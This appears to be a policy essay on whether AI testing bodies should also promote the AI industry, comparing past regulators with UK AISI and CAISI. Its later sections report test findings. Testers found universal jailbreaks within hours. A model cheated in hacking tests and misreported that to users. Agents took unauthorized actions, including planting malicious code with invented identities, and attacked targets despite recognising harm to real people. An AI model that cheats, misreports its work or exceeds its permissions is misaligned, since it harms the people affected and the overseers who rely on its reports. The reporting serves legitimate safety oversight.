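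This case is hard to interpret because President Reagan and the congressional committees that set the agency's budget pressed it for more timber. An agency that follows such pressure is doing as it is told, whatever the statute says. Biber accepts this but argues that the neglect also came from inside the agency, from its foresters' training and the way it taught newcomers to think. That seems right about the owl, since pressure to sell timber doesn't fully explain the agency's reluctance to count owls. But the case cannot show how much of the neglect came from poor measurement and how much from politics.

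The reason for the neglect affects what a reform can achieve. If an agency neglects safety because nobody can see its safety work, better measurement or a separate office may help. A separate office may not help if the government prefers growth to safety, since the government can underfund that office or appoint a compliant head.

Biber doubts that splitting agencies is often a good remedy. He calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would face the original conflict.

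### Leniency towards the industry

The multitask model explains why an official might do too little checking, but not why an official who finds a fault in a product might keep quiet about it.

Regulatory capture is one explanation. Tirole traces it to an agency knowing more about an industry than the legislature does, which lets officials favor a firm through what they choose to report. A firm can also capture a body that has only a safety task, but a duty to promote the industry makes capture harder to recognize, because an official who is lenient with a firm can say, perhaps sincerely, that this was part of the job.

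Job moves between agency and industry may have a similar effect. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. But such hopes can also make officials stricter. A lawyer who wants a job at a law firm may bring difficult cases to show legal skill, and a tester may become more employable by finding a fault that the developer missed. The danger is greatest when firms value friendly contacts more than technical skill, and officials who do promotion work have more opportunity to make those contacts.

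Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers some support for strict conflict-of-interest rules. In the model, employers should restrict people's outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, bans on owning shares in the industry, such as the one imposed on the FAA's head in 1958, are more useful for safety officials, whose results are hard to measure, than for officials whose results anyone can check.

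Officials may also be lenient because people don't like to find fault with something they have promoted. Suppose an official gives a young AI company a large grant in March and tests its model in September. A bad result would make the official's decision to award the grant look like a mistake. Assigning the test to someone who had no part in the grant would remove this motive, but a bigger safety budget would not.

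### Would a safety-only body be too cautious?

An agency with one clear mission tends to neglect whatever lies outside it. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that diplomats take little interest in embassy security and that power engineers think less about the environment than about efficient generators. The law professor Yoon Ho Alex Lee (2019) criticizes the idea that agencies should stick to a core mission, partly because it encourages selective attention. A body with only a safety task may therefore neglect the benefits of the products it delays, since more people will blame it for an accident than for a late benefit.

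Drug approval is the standard example. If a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims can be identified and the legislature holds hearings. If it delays a good drug, some patients die because they didn't get it, but their families may never know that.

Suppose a regulator can approve a drug now or wait a year for another trial. Approving it now would save 1,000 lives that year. But there is a 10% chance that the drug has a hidden fault, which the trial would reveal and which would otherwise kill 3,000 people. The expected loss is 300 lives, so approving now saves 700 more lives on average than waiting. But if officials get full blame for deaths from the drug and only a tenth of the credit for lives it saves, they will weigh the 300 expected deaths against credit for only 100 lives saved, and wait.

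The same mechanism made the official with 100 hours neglect safety, but here the benefits of speed are hard to see and the harm is obvious. The multitask model therefore supports a separate safety body only where the harm from leniency is less visible than the harm from delay. If a product's faults quickly produce identifiable victims, its regulator may already be cautious enough without a change to its mandate.

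Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, is too slow depends on how many patients would gain from faster approval and how many faults the extra trials catch. The FDA also has goals besides safety. Biber counts it among the agencies with conflicting goals because the law requires it both to ensure that drugs are safe and effective and to review them promptly.

That duty suggests a partial answer to the objection. A legislature can require a safety body to consider what patients or other users lose by waiting, without asking it to help the industry grow. Deadlines for decisions can serve the same purpose.

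Another answer, from Tirole, is that government may work better when different offices argue for different interests. Each then has a reason to find evidence that the others would leave out. A one-sided safety body does less harm if a business ministry argues for the benefits and someone above both decides. Drug companies and patients' groups can also argue for speed without the regulator's help. But deciding between the two sides takes up a minister's or legislature's time, and saving that time is a major reason governments delegate decisions to agencies.

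Over-caution is a bigger worry when the safety body makes the final decision, as it usually does with licensing. An AI safety institute without enforcement power can at worst frighten buyers with a false alarm.

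## Did safety improve when other industries separated the two tasks?

Safety probably improved in some respects, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the separation. The United States separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 1975 and offshore drilling safety from oil leasing in 2011. Japan moved nuclear safety regulation out of its industry ministry in 2012. Governments usually changed the rules at the same time, and two of the three splits followed disasters that would have made companies more careful anyway. The United States has since loosened the nuclear separation and partly undone the offshore one.

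### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both tasks in 1954, in the law that first made commercial nuclear power possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the AEC's safety work. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back a new industry.

By the 1960s critics were saying that the AEC's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. The AEC first tried to separate the tasks internally, giving regulation its own director in 1961 and moving the regulators to a different site in 1963. The complaints continued, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation. The internal separation had evidently failed to reassure people, but these events don't show whether it improved safety.

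President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The NRC and a separate energy research agency opened the following January, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress acted partly for safety, but it also wanted to bring together scattered energy research programs a year after the Arab oil embargo.

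In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found signs that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This isn't very surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and people tend to keep their working habits after a law changes their duties.

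No American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island. But the industry also changed how it trained operators and designed control rooms in response to that accident, so this record is weak evidence that the split improved safety. In a post on its own history, the NRC (2014) credited the separation with making oversight credible. The NRC is not a neutral judge of its own creation, but the claim is plausible because people have more reason to believe a regulator that calls a plant safe if it has no duty to promote nuclear power.

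### What does "effective separation" mean?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, made separation an international rule when it took effect in 1996. Article 8 requires each member country to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The country must also take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

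The article doesn't require the regulator to be outside a ministry that promotes nuclear power. The test in the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is similar: whether a regulator can make safety decisions without undue influence and is functionally separate from anyone with an interest in the result, neither of which can be settled by looking at an organization chart. The convention has no penalties, so enforcement consists of member countries reporting on themselves and questioning one another at regular meetings.

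Japan was a member, and its arrangement shows how broadly the word "effective" could be interpreted. From 2001 its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), formally belonged to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. An IAEA team that reviewed the arrangement in 2007 still considered NISA effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested only that Japanese law could make this clearer.

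### Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. TEPCO and NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. NISA also did not pass on emergency measures that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

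NISA knew about the danger and still did not make TEPCO act. This is stronger evidence against combined mandates than the FAA's record, because the FAA learned of the redesign of the 737 MAX's flight software only after a crash. However, the commission also blamed NISA's lack of expertise and its closeness to TEPCO, and a separate agency could have had both problems. The commission warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

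Japan's government first planned to move the regulator to the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 with five commissioners. The Environment Ministry houses the authority but does not direct its decisions. In 2013 the authority introduced stricter standards that existing plants also had to meet. In November 2024 it refused a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga on the west coast, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

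A regulator inside the industry ministry might well have found that decision harder to make. But the 2012 reform also let the new authority apply new standards to old plants, which NISA had no legal power to do. That power may have mattered more than independence.

Accident figures also reveal little about whether separating the two tasks improved safety. Idle reactors are easier to keep safe, and Carrigan (2012) noted in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation on regulators with more than one task, that less than 5% of Japan's remaining reactors were running in March 2012.

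### Oil leases and drilling safety

The American offshore case is the best documented, and it began with a merger in 1982. Until then, one bureau of the Department of the Interior sold offshore oil leases while another supervised the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The two duplicated work and fought over jurisdiction. Poor collection, including failure to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it, cost the government several hundred million dollars a year.

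Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed, regulated drilling safety and collected the revenue. Leasing was the promotion task, since its purpose was to increase oil and gas production in federal waters.

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died and about five million barrels of oil spilled. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that combining leasing with safety had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals", as Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

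By then Interior was already breaking up the MMS. It moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

BSEE was slow to improve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that the bureau still used investigation procedures from before the explosion and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 the bureau had made its environmental staff report to headquarters instead of regional managers, so that their concerns would carry more weight. It reversed this change in 2015 without recording a clear reason. A year after its 2016 report, GAO was still concerned about the commitment of BSEE's leaders.

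BSEE acted on GAO's 2016 recommendations over the next five years. In 2021 GAO took the restructuring of offshore oversight off its list of high-risk government programs, as an industry group reported in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021). BSEE had no leasing work, so divided attention can't explain the delay.

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) is more favorable. It concluded that the industry and BSEE had become considerably better at managing the risk of a catastrophe, and it listed a regulator with a "singular focus on safety" among the important reforms. But it attributed the improvement to new safety management systems, stricter rules on well control, better training, shared data on near misses, and inspections aimed at the riskiest sites. A combined agency could have introduced all of these,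 though perhaps less willingly.

The committee lacked the data to measure how the risk had changed, so it had to rely on judgment. The numbers of reported fires and leaks were generally low but varied from year to year without a clear trend. The committee also pointed out that reorganization had not fixed a weakness in BSEE's authority. Contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, but BSEE cannot directly require them to follow its safety-management rules.

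### Did conflicting missions cause the spill?

Carrigan studied the MMS from its creation to its breakup and disputes much of the usual account. He considers two alleged conflicts, one between safety and revenue collection and the other between safety and leasing.

Some suspected that the agency went easy on drillers because more oil brought in more money. Carrigan found that the revenue and safety staff had little to do with each other. In September 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado.

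The MMS could keep some lease income for its own budget, as critics also pointed out. Congress fixed the amount in advance at less than the agency expected to collect, so issuing one more lease would not have given it more to spend. Most of the criticism from Congress and its auditors before 2010 also concerned revenue collection, not safety, which makes it less likely that the agency was sacrificing safety to collect revenue well.

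Leasing and safety were much closer. Their staff shared offices and studies and worked under the same law, so Carrigan accepts that the two goals could conflict. But he asks why safety should have been the one to lose. His answer is that Congress, presidents and the public all wanted more oil:

- In 1995 Congress reduced the payments that companies owed on deepwater oil, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998.
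- In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year.
- From the mid-1990s until the spill, it held no hearings with agency staff that focused on safety regulation.
- In 1991 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that they would put the environment before economic growth. By early 2010 slightly more of them chose growth.

Carrigan doubts that a separate safety regulator would have behaved very differently under this pressure, and he does not claim to have shown that the MMS neglected safety. Oil spills were at historically low levels until its last year, though he recognizes that a good record can hide the risk of a rare catastrophe. However, inspectors in one Louisiana office did commit misconduct by accepting meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from the companies they inspected.

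Carrigan's argument is convincing on revenue but less so on leasing. A combined mandate can strengthen the effect of political pressure, because a government that wants more leases can get them more easily if the leasing and safety staff have the same boss. Carrigan concedes that separation might help by shielding safety officials from such pressure.

Some evidence suggests that the split made safety more visible. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that it put a safety official in the department's regular leadership meetings. Before the split, offshore safety had largely come up there only after an incident. If safety work loses out because superiors don't see it, as in the multitask model, a place in those meetings could matter a good deal. Cruickshank added that a combined agency could give safety the same prominence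 if its managers wanted to.

### Do regulators with other tasks perform worse?

Carrigan also compared regulators across the American government. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program. He matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and used the part of the grade that measured whether programs achieved their goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He counted an agency as having mixed tasks if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another kind. He added survey results on how well staff understood their agency's aims.

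| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to agency goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and other tasks | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |

Agencies with mixed tasks scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest after Carrigan controlled for their funding and political leaning. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. Part of the gap seems to come from staff being less sure of their agency's goals, but most of it remained after he accounted for the survey answers. Mixing other kinds of program, such as research with grants, usually made no significant difference.

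The agencies with mixed tasks scored about equally badly on both kinds of work, with 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else. These scores are more consistent with the theory of Dewatripont and his co-authors, in which officials with several missions have weaker incentives to pursue any of them. They don't fit the idea that the agencies sacrificed regulation to do their other work well.

These results are limited evidence about promotion and safety. The second task could be anything from research to paying benefits, and only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The grades measured whether programs met their stated goals, not whether accidents became rarer. They also seem to have been biased toward agencies with conservative leanings, and Carrigan could adjust for this only roughly.

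Congress may also give mixed tasks to agencies in fields where any agency would struggle. Carrigan's estimates imply that an average agency with mixed tasks would score about 20% higher without the mixture, but nobody has tested this by splitting such agencies at random. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, addresses this more directly. It attributes much of the poor performance of agencies with many programs to having to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms.

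### Why accident records settle so little

Even a long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a reform worked. Suppose the old arrangement carried a 1 in 40 chance of a catastrophic blowout each year, and separating the two tasks halved it to 1 in 80. The chance of 15 years without a blowout would be about 68% under the old arrangement and 83% under the new one. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the reform had worked should be only about 55% confident after 15 years without a blowout.

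There is also no comparison group, because the United States replaced the MMS for all its rigs and Japan replaced NISA for all its reactors. The choice of cases is another problem. Combined regulators attract inquiries when something goes wrong, and other combined regulators may have worked for decades without anyone asking about their mandates.

Records of what regulators knew and decided are more useful than accident counts. The Japanese inquiry shows that a regulator inside a promoting ministry can fail to act on a known danger. Three Mile Island and BSEE's slow start show that a separate regulator can also have serious weaknesses. I therefore expect separation to help most where safety officials already know about a problem and their superiors do not want to hear about it.

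### Putting the tasks back together

The American government has recently moved away from this separation in both industries. In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

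Even with the new wording, the NRC's mandate is narrower than the AEC's was. The NRC does not fund reactors or look for customers, and a regulator can try to avoid needless delay without promoting anything. But officials may disagree about which delays are needless, and the industry can cite the new wording when they do.

President Trump went further in an executive order on May 23, 2025. He said the NRC's mission should include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety, and told the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing decisions. He also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The NRC is still separate from the Department of Energy, but separation protects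 a regulator less if the president can remove its members at will. It is too early to see any effect on reactor safety.

The reversal is more literal offshore, where the Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April 2026 that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The secretary signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on July 10. Interior argued that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems, and that a single bureau could improve safety and serve the administration's goal of energy dominance. The safety rules adopted since 2010 stay in force.

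Interior was only partly right when it also argued that failures by companies, not the way the MMS was organized, were the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Companies made the fatal mistakes on the rig, but the National Academies committee wrote that the independent studies of the disaster had focused on management, organization and regulation.

Interior kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. Carrigan's account implies that it kept the wrong office separate. He found little conflict between revenue and safety, whose staff had worked in different states, and much more potential for conflict between leasing and safety, which Interior has now rejoined. However, his history supports Interior's complaint about coordination, since the government created the MMS partly because separate bureaus had worked together badly.

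The merger won't be a clean test either. According to Northey and Stevenson, the two bureaus had already shrunk from about 1,500 staff under President Biden to about 1,000, and the administration proposed cutting them to 874. A 2025 law also requires more lease sales, and the new agency will oversee seabed mining as well. If accidents increase, it will be hard to tell whether the merger, the staff cuts or the extra drilling caused the increase.

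Two days before the secretary signed the order, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine the plan, as Rep. Jared Huffman's office reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). The head of the new agency must report to the secretary by July 2027 on what the agency has done to expand and modernize inspections.

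## Does promotion bring the access and expertise that oversight needs?

AI oversight depends on access to unreleased models and people who can test them well, but a government body seems able to get both without promoting the industry. UK AISI is not tasked with promotion. By mid-2026 it had more money and staff than its American counterpart, which is, and developers were crediting it with far more findings. But in September, developers reportedly began keeping new models from it. A tester without legal powers can lose its access at any time, whatever its mandate.

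### The case for combining

Supporters of combined mandates can cite the 737 MAX too. The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, yet Boeing's employees apparently never told the agency about the simulator test that went badly. A company may tell more to an agency it sees as a partner, because such an agency wants the product to succeed and is less likely to use a candid admission against the company.

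Promotion may also help with hiring. The engineers who are best at finding flaws in a frontier model could usually work for a developer instead, and many of them like building things. A body that helps an industry grow can offer them some of that work, while one that only restrains the industry may struggle to recruit them.

Combining promotion and safety could also lead to better decisions. Suppose a model helps hospitals fix their software but also helps criminals break into it. One office with both tasks can compare the two effects. Two offices would each argue for one side and leave the decision to a minister who knows less than either of them. A body that serves growth also has supporters in government when budgets are tight, whereas a new government may see an office that works only on safety as an obstacle and close it.

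### How voluntary testing works

The US AI Safety Institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that covered joint research and access to models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

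In a typical round of testing, the developer gives the testers a nearly finished model. They measure what it can do, try to get past its safeguards, and report what they find. The developer fixes some of the flaws and may let the testers try again. It then decides when to release the model and usually summarizes the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its tests.

Government testers often get access that customers don't. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and that developers give it versions with weaker safeguards. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to discuss an attack may still be able to carry one out. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policies, the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, and immediate reports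 of what the filters had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that real attackers would have none of this.

But the testers may not get enough time. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI said its results were interim because the testing window was compressed. Its tests were still running when Anthropic released the models. Uneven access can also weaken comparisons between models. UK AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but not that of the older OpenAI models it was compared with.

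The developer also controls much of what the public reads. Anthropic quoted UK AISI's conclusions about cyberattacks, while OpenAI summarized them.

### What have government testers found?

UK AISI's best-known test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 later succeeded in six of ten and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. When OpenAI published its card in July, no model had completed a similar simulation that included some basic defenses. UK AISI concluded that such models could attack small, poorly secured business networks once inside them. Its simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results are weaker evidence about well-defended companies.

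These abilities have grown faster than the testers expected. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models then substantially exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

The findings on safeguards are less favorable to developers. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within a few hours. These jailbreaks work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI worked to block the ones it heard about, but UK AISI expected to find more like them.

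With Fable 5, UK AISI again found a jailbreak within a few hours, though it worked only on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the same approach sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. A public contest on similar safeguards had drawn about 100,000 attempts without producing a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because contestants had to complete whole tasks and could not use highly automated attacks, but it suggests that a few skilled people with good access can find weaknesses that a large crowd misses.

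UK AISI also checks whether models misbehave without being told to. It found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the hacking tests. In other tests, it often called a strategy cheating in its private reasoning, then played it down or omitted it when reporting to the user.

### Did the American testers find less?

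Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the two bodies using these system cards and reported that both cards list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards largely support this, since each has four sections on UK AISI's work and no section heading that names CAISI.

Anthropic's card does mention an unnamed "additional external partner", which tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers about hacking. That partner may have been CAISI. CAISI may also have privately reported flaws that the companies chose not to mention or weren't free to. Transformer reported that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June. So we can't conclude that CAISI's testers found less just because the cards give it less public credit.

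Even so, the comparison counts against the argument that an oversight body needs a promotion task to get access. UK AISI had no such task, and companies still gave it unreleased models, weakened safeguards and confidential details of how the filters worked.

### Promotion, weakness or something else?

Developers may give a tester access because it promotes their industry or because it can't punish them. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by looking at bodies that both promote the industry and have the power to punish developers, and at bodies that do neither.

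| Body | Promotes the industry | Can compel it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Not directly | No | Agreements with two developers |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Yes | No | Agreements with five developers |
| UK AISI, to August 2026 | Not directly | No | Major models before release |
| SecureBio, a private nonprofit | No | No | GPT-5.6 before release |
| US bank examiners | No | Yes | Banks' records and staff |
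| FAA before 1996 | Yes | Yes | Manufacturers' data, as a condition of approval |

The two public institutes are imperfect tests because both belonged to ministries that promote business. SecureBio, a private group that studies catastrophic biological risks, is a better test. OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with the biological content filters switched off, and shared incident reports with METR, another private testing group. Neither group has a duty to help OpenAI grow. But a company can choose its private testers, and it may choose ones it expects to get on with.

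The promotion tasks that CAISI had gained by 2026 are only one possible reason for its wider access that year. Models had also become much better at hacking, and CAISI announced the new agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance of new models. A developer might well sign a voluntary agreement in the hope of avoiding that requirement.

An oversight body can have access without promoting an industry or relying on its goodwill. American law, for example, lets bank examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. But examiners keep most of what they find confidential, so the public doesn't necessarily learn more when an oversight body has a legal right of access.

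The 737 MAX case is a fair warning against relying on legal powers alone. But the FAA still had a duty to encourage aviation at the time, and being friendly to the industry didn't get it the simulator result either.

Good testing is useful to companies, which gives them a simpler reason to cooperate. UK AISI found jailbreaks that OpenAI then worked to block before criminals could use them. That benefit depends on the testers' skill and discretion, which a body can have without promoting innovation.

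### When developers say no

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted partners, without first giving it to UK AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations did get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only in September, after waiting months for it.

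The refusal may not have been an isolated decision. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Only days before the first, UK AISI had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

Some British officials suspected that American companies were deferring to the Trump administration, which in June had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even while Anthropic could offer it only to selected American organizations (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), so deference can't be the whole explanation.

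UK AISI's lack of a promotion task can't explain the refusals, though supporters of combined mandates might argue that it does, because American testers kept their access. UK AISI had no promotion task in June either, when it was testing Mythos 5. Its lack of enforcement power can't explain the change, since it had none before or after. Nationality is a better guess, because an American developer has much more to fear from the US government than from the British one.

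### Would testers hold back to keep their access?

A body that depends on goodwill has a reason not to offend, and UK AISI had at least given cause for offense. In August it reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. UK AISI had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the test did not reflect ordinary use.

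About a month later Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model. The company gave no reason and did not link its decision to the findings, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted. In August it had said publicly that it looked forward to working with UK AISI on the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened security, which might be a more ordinary reason for the refusal. OpenAI, whose models also featured in the August report, still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

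The evidence for punishment is therefore weak. But testers at other institutes saw the same sequence of events and can't be sure it was a coincidence, so they may word embarrassing findings more gently in future.

UK AISI has not obviously done so. In October its researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reran simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often assumed that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The August report is better evidence of independence, though, because by October UK AISI had already lost access to new models and so had less to lose by speaking plainly.

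Companies can also go to another reviewer. Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that, in the week the Mythos 5.1 refusal became public, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. The main argument for compulsory access is that even an excellent examiner has some reason to be agreeable if the developer can replace it.

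### Does talent follow promotion?

There is little sign that promotion brings the access and expertise oversight needs. Transformer reported that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But Christiano joined in 2024, when the center was still a safety institute. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

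Both bodies offer staff much the same technical work, testing the most capable models before anyone else sees them, which few people outside the companies can do. That work seems more likely to attract staff than helping an industry that can easily pay for its own promotion. In that case, UK AISI may find it harder to keep its staff if developers keep withholding models.

Money probably matters more than the mandate. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a temporary loan, and UK AISI has almost six times as much. The British institute has up to twice as much per employee, but some of the money goes on computing and grants, so this is a poor guide to salaries. Governments can pay for expertise without adding a promotion mandate. Congress lets federal bank regulators pay above the ordinary civil service scale because they compete with banks for staff.

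Political interference can undo good recruitment even at a body with promotion tasks. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic.

### Does serving growth protect a body or improve its decisions?

CAISI survived a change of government that could have closed it, and its new tasks may have helped. But Transformer judged that the center had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. UK AISI had no growth task, but it had a larger budget than CAISI and apparently more influence across government.

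The June decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a chance for one body to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. CAISI was responsible for both promotion and safety, and it seems to have tested the model days before the restrictions. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. Giving one office both tasks doesn't prevent a fight over growth and safety if people above that office make the decision.

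## What happens when AI testing sits inside a business or technology ministry?

In Britain, which has the fullest record, ministers seem to have influenced what their AI testers may do more than what the testers report. UK AISI has published warnings that were awkward for its own minister. But it has no legal existence apart from its department. Ministers have renamed it, changed its tasks, moved it across government and let a plan for compulsory tests lapse, all without needing an act of Parliament.

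### From the technology department to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 and put a task force on advanced AI inside it. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT had a combined mandate from the start, because it was also responsible for building up the British AI industry.

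Keir Starmer's government renamed the institute in February 2025. A minister could change its work just by giving an instruction. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He had also launched a team there to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

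Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The business ministry took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The AI Security Institute (AISI) moved instead to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A ministers' letter in September, described in Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), confirmed that DBIST got AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while AISI went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains the core of the Cabinet Office. After the move, AISI's website still described the institute as a directorate of the abolished department.

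The ministry that seeks AI investment no longer runs the testers, which on paper separates the two functions, but the government did not give independence as its reason. The fact sheet describes the move as part of a drive to spread AI through the civil service. The office that now houses the testers also houses an AI Taskforce meant to promote growth through AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, so one politician still answers for both tasks. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned how much of this divided work Narayan would oversee.

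The institute's new parent department has somewhat different interests. DSIT wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, whereas the Cabinet Office is mainly a buyer of AI tools for civil servants. Insecure products would harm it, so it has a reason to want honest tests, but it also has a reason to dislike a bad report on a tool it has already given to thousands of officials.

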